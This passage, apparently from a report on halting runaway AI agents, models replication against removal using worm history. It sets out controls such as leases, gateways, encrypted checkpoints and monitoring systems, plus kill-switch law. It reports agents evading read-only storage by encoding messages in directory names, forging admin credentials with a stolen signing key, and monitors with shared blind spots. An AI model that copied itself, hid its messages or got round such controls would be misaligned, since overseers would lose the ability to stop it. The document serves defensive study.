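The formula for *n* copies also assumes that the chance of removing one copy is independent of whether another is removed. But copies of the same agent usually have the same software and behave similarly, so a rule that detects one may detect them all. If defenders have an even chance of finding such a rule and removing every copy, and *μ*/*λ* stays at 0.8 otherwise, the chance of removing all twenty copies rises from 1 per cent to about 51 per cent, almost all of which comes from finding the rule.

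A weakness that many machines share raises *λ*, because it gives the copies many targets at once. *λ* falls as owners install the update that fixes the weakness, although some owners never install it.

Defenders' checks can also share a blind spot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports on a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring with 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed the same half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. If each trial had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching an attack, ten trials would catch it at least once 99.9 per cent of the time. Repeating the same check adds little when it can't recognise how the copies behave, so defenders need several different ways to find them.

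### How fast defenders had to react to worms

Computer worms, which spread from machine to machine without human help, provide a historical test of the model. In July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected machines doubled roughly every 37 minutes. In January 2003, the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached about 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

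Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), asked how quickly defences would have to respond to contain worms like these. They simulated two defences against a worm like Code-Red. Blocking the addresses of infected machines, which requires identifying each new infection separately, worked only if the defences reacted within roughly 20 minutes. Recognising the worm's content and blocking it wherever it came from allowed roughly two hours. This is another case of a shared weakness, since a single rule about content applies to every copy.

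By a simple calculation, Code-Red would need about 12 doublings, or just over seven hours, to spread from one machine to one per cent of its eventual total. Slammer, a faster worm, infected at least 75,000 machines and would have reached one per cent of that number in about 80 seconds, which is too little time for any human team to investigate an alert and agree on a response.

Under OpenAI's new procedure after the Hugging Face incident, an automated monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, according to Axios. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is less time than the Code-Red worm took to double, but three times as long as the Slammer worm took to reach most of its targets. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and it aims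 eventually to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. The 30 minutes start only when the monitor raises an alert, and the procedure applies to agents on machines that OpenAI can pause.

### Conficker and the slow clean-up of other people's machines

Stopping the spread doesn't remove the copies already in place. The Conficker worm, which appeared in late 2008, infected several million Windows computers. Security companies and internet organisations took control of the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. This technique, called sinkholing, kept the attackers from using the machines and let the defenders count them.

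Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied six years of data on Conficker infections. By the end of that period, the attackers had abandoned Conficker, but nearly a million machines were still infected. Some countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no visible effect on clean-up rates. Infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP computers.

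If the number of infected machines fell from five million to one million over six years, for example, each machine had only about a 24 per cent chance of becoming clean in a given year. Defenders knew about the worm, could recognise it and had tools to remove it. Removal was slow because the computers belonged to millions of people who had little reason to act, since a worm without instructions caused few noticeable problems. A dormant copy of an agent might attract just as little attention.

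### Emotet and removal through a common point

A coordinated takedown can be much faster if the infected machines depend on the same servers. Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. The US Department of Justice counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over Emotet's several hundred servers around the world and used them to send the infected computers a replacement file. The file cut the criminals' connection and, on 25 April, uninstalled Emotet.

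The police did not have to contact 1.6 million owners, because the computers were already accepting files from Emotet's servers. In the model, controlling the servers raised *μ* for every connected copy at once. Computers that stayed offline could not receive the file, and the file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. In November 2021, researchers found a new version of Emotet spreading through another botnet, so someone could still create new copies after the takedown.

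For a leaked invoice agent, the nearest equivalent to Emotet's servers would be a hosted model that all the copies call. If each copy runs an open-weight model on its own machine and needs no instructions from the others, defenders have no shared system to target.

### Where the comparison with worms fails

Worms and bots run on ordinary computers, but a large model needs scarce hardware. The 1 TB of weights in the earlier example would need at least 13 data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each, before counting the attention cache. Whoever pays for these chips is likely to notice unexplained work on them. Large models therefore have far fewer potential hosts than worms did, and a cloud company can shut down a suspicious account much faster than millions of households can clean their computers.

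Size also slows copying. Even at a full gigabit per second, each 1 TB copy would take 2.2 hours to send, so a model of this size could not spread nearly as fast as Slammer. However, smaller models reduce both obstacles. In Palisade Research's test, Qwen3.6-27B ran on one A100, a data-centre chip. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights are about 54 GB, which a gigabit connection can send in just over seven minutes. This model also succeeded more often than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so a larger model isn't necessarily better at spreading.

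An agent that calls a hosted model can copy itself without moving the model's weights. The provider can close the copies' account, but it first has to distinguish the agent from its other customers. Open-weight models are widely used for legitimate purposes. According to Liu and colleagues, in late 2025 they accounted for about a third of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Finding a server that runs such a model is therefore weak evidence of a runaway copy.

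The other main difference favours the agents. Code-Red followed fixed instructions, so defenders who understood one copy understood them all. An agent can try another approach when one fails and change its behaviour after a defender removes other copies. In the model, *λ* and *μ* would then change during the race. A detection rule may stop working once the remaining copies no longer match it, and past removal rates would poorly predict future ones.

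### The case for and against large-scale replication

In a 2024 threat model for METR, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes described rogue agents that replicate outside human control. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) cites their work among scenarios in which an AI uses the internet to spread across the world's computers and coordinate its copies.

Recent results make the entry stage of such a scenario more plausible than it was in 2024. In Palisade's test, the success rate of Claude models rose from about 5 per cent to 81 per cent within a year, and copies could make further copies. But no test described here shows a large population of agents paying for its own hardware for months while defenders try to remove it. According to The Decoder, Palisade's public simulator assumes that agents would spread as well in the real world as in the test, which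 AISI and the experts in Live Science question. The scenario depends on whether *λ* can stay above *μ* on defended machines, and nobody has measured either rate there.

METR has since assessed the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies, where defenders have much more control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. A developer's own data centres have the chips and weights that a copy would struggle to obtain elsewhere, but the developer can also inspect and switch off those machines if it detects the copy.

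### Technical responses on a global scale

Vermeer considered what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity's survival. He looked for options with global reach that the country could carry out alone and at short notice. The birth-death model helps compare these options.

| Option | Intended effect on the race | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude | Destroys many copies at once | Enormous damage to human infrastructure and a risk of nuclear war |
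| Shutting down the internet | Lowers *λ* | Many redundant connections, and harm to the people trying to respond |
| Software that competes with the AI for computing power | Lowers *λ* | It may lose the competition or be hard to remove afterwards |
| "Hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes copies | Raises *μ* | It may be too weak if people restrict it and dangerous if they don't |

A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions, and ordinary buildings would still protect some of the equipment inside. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack. In the model, the surviving copies could also replace those destroyed, unless the damage changed the rates of copying (*λ*) and removal (*μ*). If pulses destroyed 99 per cent of 10,000 copies and *μ*/*λ* remained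 at 0.8, the remaining hundred would have about a one in five billion chance of dying out.

The internet has no central switch. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some.

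Another target would be the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other servers keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would leave existing copies of the AI running. People would have to find and remove them without the internet, so *μ* might fall along with *λ*.

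Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative. An AI hunting a rogue AI could have whole data centres at its disposal, while the rogue AI might have to collect computing power from scattered machines. He concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and agree in advance on how to respond together.

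These responses are for an extreme case. The study leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, and Vermeer told Hall in September 2026 that local action could be enough for the kinds of incidents seen so far.

### No one has authority over every machine

All the successful removals in this history required someone with the right to act on the machines. AISI could contain agents on its own research systems, and police in several countries could take over Emotet's servers in their own jurisdictions. The defenders who monitored Conficker could count infected computers but had no general right to repair them.

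*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides agent systems into three tiers that resemble the zones of control described earlier. The outermost tier, the open internet, has no central authority, and control there depends on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action.

For the company with the leaked invoice agent, removal therefore begins with finding out who can act on each machine. The company could ask a cloud provider to suspend an account or report stolen credentials to the service that issued them. If a machine's owner refuses to help, it may need a court or the police, possibly in another country. Each step adds to the average life of a copy, and a few days can determine whether copies are removed as fast as new ones appear. The company can save some of that time by arranging emergency contacts with its main providers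 beforehand and agreeing on what evidence they need, but it can't do this with owners it doesn't yet know about.

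## Which controls on saved state are practical

Suppose the company now runs 2,000 agents. Two cloud providers host 1,000 and 800 of them, and a partner firm that answers suppliers' questions runs the other 200 on its own servers. The company wants to state a guarantee for each level of halting, so it chooses these settings:

- Each agent has a 60-second lease and renews it every 30 seconds, which sends the controller about 67 requests a second.
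- No action takes longer than 30 seconds.
- Every payment passes through a gateway that checks the agent's epoch as it commits the payment. The gateways refresh their stored permissions every 60 seconds and hold future payments until the due date instead of passing them to the bank early.
- Supervisors retry a failed task within two minutes.
- The company encrypts every checkpoint, and programs may keep a key in memory for five minutes.
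- Backups expire after 30 days.

### The guarantee at each level

When an engineer orders a stop, a script stops renewing leases, raises the epoch at the gateways and sets the desired number of agents to zero on both clouds. It then kills the processes, disables the checkpoint keys and deletes the checkpoints from live storage. The table gives the longest time each level should take, counted from the order.

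| Level | On the two clouds | At the partner, if it supplies no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effects stopped | 90 seconds | 90 seconds for payments through the company's gateways, indeterminate for anything the agents do through the partner's own systems |
| Restart prevented | 2 minutes | Indeterminate |
| Restoration prevented | 5 minutes | Indeterminate, because the partner may have kept a key or a readable copy |
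| All copies removed | 30 days | Indeterminate |

The 90 seconds is the lease term plus the time the longest action takes. Most payments will stop sooner, because a gateway refuses them as soon as it receives the new epoch. The full 90 seconds applies only to a gateway that the order can't reach.

The five minutes apply to disabling the keys, which an administrator can reverse. Permanent erasure takes 2 hours and 10 minutes, based on the earlier figures for replacing the master key. The company should state both times.

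The 30 days begin when the script deletes the live checkpoints. If the script misses one and an engineer deletes it two days later, the last backup containing that checkpoint expires on day 32. Investigators may also want to keep a checkpoint as evidence. The company can encrypt that checkpoint under a separate key that only the investigators can use, but it can't claim that all copies are gone until the investigators delete theirs.

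### What happens when an assumption fails

Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others in place.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|
| An agent's clock runs one per cent slow | Effects stop after 90.6 seconds |
| A batch of payments takes ten minutes | Effects stop after 11 minutes |
| A suspended virtual machine wakes up after its lease has expired | The agent tries to pay, but the gateway refuses |
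| The controller restarts from an old backup and renews leases again | The agents keep running, but gateways that saved the new epoch refuse their payments |
| An agent has found a bank password | Payments by that route have no time limit until the bank cancels the password |
| Some backups contain unencrypted checkpoints | Restoration is possible for up to 30 days instead of 5 minutes |
| An archive keeps monthly backups for a year | Removing all copies takes up to a year |

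A slow clock or a long action extends the deadline by an amount the company can calculate, but the bank password removes the deadline because it bypasses both the lease and the gateway. Searching for forgotten passwords is therefore a better use of the engineers' time than shortening the lease.

### Controls on what agents save and start

Five further controls limit how much state accumulates and what an agent can do with it.

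With **short-lived sessions**, the platform ends every run after a set time, such as eight hours, and a new run starts from the original task and a summary. This helps the controller stop an agent only if each new session needs the controller's permission. If the platform starts the next session automatically, it can restart a stopped agent, as the scheduler did with the invoice agent at 14:01.

Checkpoints can be kept in storage that only the platform can write to. The harness saves them, and the agent has no permission to change them, so it can't rewrite its history or replace its current state with another one. The agent can still influence what the harness saves, because the transcript contains its own words.

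The rule also has to cover every shared store, and a store is not read-only if an agent can create a directory in it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents rebuilt their message board by encoding messages in directory names.

**Expiry dates on memory.** The system deletes each note on a set date unless someone renews it. A summary should expire no later than the first of its sources to expire, or it will preserve information from a deleted note. Some notes will expire while they are still useful, so facts such as a supplier's bank details belong in an ordinary business database.

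**Quotas on new agents.** The platform limits how many agents can exist at once, but this alone doesn't prevent replacements. If the limit is 2,000 and an engineer kills 100 agents, 100 places become free, so the stop script has to lower the quota before it kills any agents.

**Credentials that agents cannot issue** let an agent use its permission but not create another one for itself or a helper. The key that signs credentials must be on a system the agent can't reach. In the July 2026 incident, agents obtained the repository's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials.

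The table compares these controls with the main ones from earlier sections. The last column gives the highest level each control helps to reach, though none reaches it alone.

| Control | Use today | Main cost | What has to be true | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | Short-lived credentials are common | A long controller outage halts every agent | Agents or gateways enforce the expiry | Effects stopped |
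| External gate with a fence | Some products and open-source programs | A short delay per action, and no actions during an outage | Every effect passes through the gate | Effects stopped |
| Credentials that agents cannot issue | Common practice in cloud systems | A separate service has to approve each new credential | The signing key stays out of reach | Effects stopped |
| Quotas on new agents | A standard feature of Kubernetes | Sudden increases in work have to wait | The platform counts every new agent | Restart prevented |
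| Short-lived sessions | Easy to add with a timer | Long tasks need a handover | Each session needs new permission | Restart prevented |
| Register of approved copies | Research prototypes | Every new copy waits for the register | The register never returns to an older state | Restart prevented |
| Platform-only storage | Ordinary access control | Agents need another place for working files | Agents share no other writable store | Restoration prevented |
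| Expiry dates on memory | A standard feature of some databases, but rare for summaries | Useful notes disappear | Summaries inherit the date | Restoration prevented |
| Encrypted checkpoints | Cloud key services support them | Losing the key loses the work | No readable copy or spare key exists | Restoration prevented |
| Fixed backup periods | Common | Less history for recovering from accidents | The list of stores is complete | All copies removed |

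Of these controls, encryption should come early because it takes full effect only when the last unencrypted backups expire, 30 days after the company starts encrypting. A gate or a quota works as soon as the company adds it.

### What less saved state would cost

An operator could make restoration much harder by saving no checkpoints at all. The cost depends on how long the tasks are. Suppose interruptions happen at random, at an average rate of *r* an hour, and each one sends the agent back to the beginning. A task that needs *T* hours of uninterrupted work then takes an average of

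(exp(*rT*) − 1)/*r*

hours, where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. With hourly checkpoints, the same formula applies to each hour of work separately. The table assumes one interruption a day on average, with instant restarts and checkpoints that take no time.

| Length of task | Average time without checkpoints | Average time with hourly checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
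| 8 hours | 9.5 hours | 8.2 hours |
| 24 hours | 41 hours | 24.5 hours |
| 72 hours | 19 days | 73.5 hours |

An agent that checks invoices for a working day could run without checkpoints, but a three-day task would be about six times slower without them.

Checkpoints also reduce the work lost when staff stop an agent by mistake. If a false alarm means losing only a few minutes of work, staff can stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. With three days of work at stake, they have a reason to wait. Removing checkpoints could therefore delay the decision to stop, even though it makes the stop more thorough.

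A compromise is to keep checkpoints but set their keys to last slightly longer than any likely interruption. Two outages at OpenAI give an idea of how long that might be. On 11 December 2024, an outage affected all of OpenAI's services for 4 hours and 22 minutes. In November 2026, users could not start new runs of its Workspace Agents for 9 hours and 42 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 11, 2026* (2026). Saved work would have survived either outage if its key lasted a day, but not if the key expired after one hour.

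The November outage also shows a risk of short sessions. If a platform ends every session after eight hours and can't start new ones for almost ten, it will eventually have no agents running.

Leases add a similar risk. If the controller had an outage as long as the one in 2024, the company would lose about 8,700 agent-hours. Running the controller on several servers would not help if a faulty update disabled all of them.

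### Stop systems in use at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how it stops its own agents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure it introduced after the July incident. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These check the agent's actions and reasoning for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern.

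The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

The monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found to be an unreliable guide to a model's goals (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

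In November 2026, the company announced a central system for carrying out a stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers every research workload that runs a model and halts output within 35 seconds of a decision. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the steps and says that the system so far covers all frontier research, with other research to follow:

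1. The monitoring system sends the identifier of the job to Control Room.
2. When the job next asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI wants to shorten it until the stop is immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default.

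Like other cut-offs at the model, Control Room doesn't replace a gateway. If actions can take up to 30 seconds, the last one could end 65 seconds after the order, and leftover scripts could run longer.

Most of the delay comes before the shutdown order. An alert can take 30 minutes to arrive, and the investigation can take another 30. An invoice agent that makes four payments a minute could make 240 in that hour, but at most six in the 90 seconds after the order. Pausing the agent as soon as the alert arrives would prevent up to 120 payments, while cutting the lease from 60 seconds to 10 would prevent about three. This supports OpenAI's goal of fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, provided that false alarms do little harm.

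### Commercial stop controls

Companies can also buy stop controls. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft claims that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but a buyer should ask which of the agent's ways of acting the product actually covers.

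If a control runs only when the agent's own software calls it, an agent that can change that software could skip the control. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, compared three tools, Galileo Agent Control and two from Microsoft, and found that all of them rely on the agent's software in this way. They describe an alternative developed by their employer, ARYA Labs. Its gate runs as a separate process on the only path to an action, and the agent can't start if the gate is unreachable.

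In the main test, an adversary tried to make an AI system modify itself 1,000 times. The gate refused all 704 changes aimed at the safety-critical core. After an operator used the kill switch, it refused another 300 changes of any kind. The developers built both the adversary and the system, which was a deterministic program rather than a language-model agent. They acknowledge that someone could cause an outage by overloading the gate, and that the gate can't stop an operator who misuses the signing key.

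### False alarms and the authority to stop

The amount of work lost to a false alarm depends on how many agents it stops. Suppose the monitor raises one false alarm per agent every 100 days, or 20 a day across the 2,000 agents, and staff need half an hour to clear each one. If they pause only the agent concerned, the company loses 10 of its 48,000 agent-hours a day. If they pause all the agents each time, every agent can be idle for 10 hours a day, a loss of 20,000 agent-hours.

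A government order in June 2026 had a similar problem of scope. Perez recounts that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

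Perez uses an escalator's stop button to illustrate two ways a stop can fail. Anyone may press it, but in February 2026 riders at a station near Boston walked past a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and he later died. Someone might also press it for no good reason, and the sudden halt can injure other riders.

It makes sense for the company to give more people the authority to take steps that are easy to reverse. Any engineer on duty could block one agent at the gateways. Stopping all 2,000 agents could require the head of the shift, and destroying checkpoint keys could require two people. The automatic monitor could have the same authority as the engineer, since wrongly blocking one agent loses half an hour of its work.

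Authority is of little use without the relevant information. A team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May 2026. The leaders who responded to the problems of 5 July did not know how significant this was, and evaluations resumed. OpenAI says it is clarifying its rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

OpenAI says that after the July incident it examined each paused workload separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which staff paused access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved unexpectedly. They turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

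### Stop drills

A company that has never carried out a full shutdown doesn't know whether its script for one works. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal from a campaign group, suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. It compares this to the test messages that keep the Washington-Moscow hotline ready for use.

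Five minutes would be enough to test the 90-second limit, and barely enough to test whether programs discard their keys. It would reveal nothing about the 30-day limit. For the invoice agents, a fuller drill could work as follows:

1. Start a group of agents that make test payments to an account the company owns.
2. Disconnect one gateway from the controller, then order a stop.
3. Find the time of the last payment in the gateways' logs.
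4. After five minutes, try to restore a checkpoint on a separate machine.
5. After 30 days, search the backups for the same checkpoint.
6. Ask the partner for its evidence, and record how long the answer takes.

Two drills a year provide little statistical evidence. If ten independent drills succeed in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A year of weekly drills without a failure would lower that limit to about 6 per cent. Small weekly drills with test agents are therefore more informative than rare shutdowns of the whole fleet, but only a full shutdown tests whether the controller and gateways can handle 2,000 agents at once.

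A drill should also test how the business manages without its agents. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, which could come from a government or a supplier as well as from their own staff. The invoice company might need enough trained people to pay its most urgent bills by hand.

### What the law requires

Few laws require these controls. Seven of the forty governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or what to preserve.

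Perez also studied about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified them under a protocol Perez had set in advance. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. That figure includes cases where stopping the system was impossible, so it doesn't measure how often stop controls fail.

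Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to order a stop. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical means. A law that only gave officials the power to order a shutdown would therefore leave much of the problem with agents unsolved.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system the Act classifies as high-risk be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Perez points out that the requirement leaves open who may stop the system, when they may do so and what counts as a safe state. An agent that pays invoices would probably not be high-risk, but for such an agent a safe state might mean that every payment is either complete or blocked. The article doesn't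 mention saved copies, so a system could have a working stop button while its checkpoints remain ready to load.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) links it to the OpenAI incident. The German broadcaster DW reports that they want to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. The bill is pending in the House of Representatives. McEachran describes two later bills. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act also aims to keep people in control of complex AI systems.

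Some critics think a compulsory switch would itself be dangerous. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes that position in its title. One risk is that an attacker who gained control of the switch could halt every connected system. Requiring several people to approve the stops that affect the most systems would reduce this risk but slow the response to an emergency.

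Companies may also face claims under more general laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over incidents including the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The case could influence what courts expect of other developers, even where no law specifically requires a stop control.

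Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every site where someone can halt it. For the 2,000 agents, those sites would include both clouds, the gateways and the partner. Until such a duty exists, the company could use its contract with the partner to require it to stop the 200 agents within 90 seconds, supply signed evidence within a day and take part in every drill.
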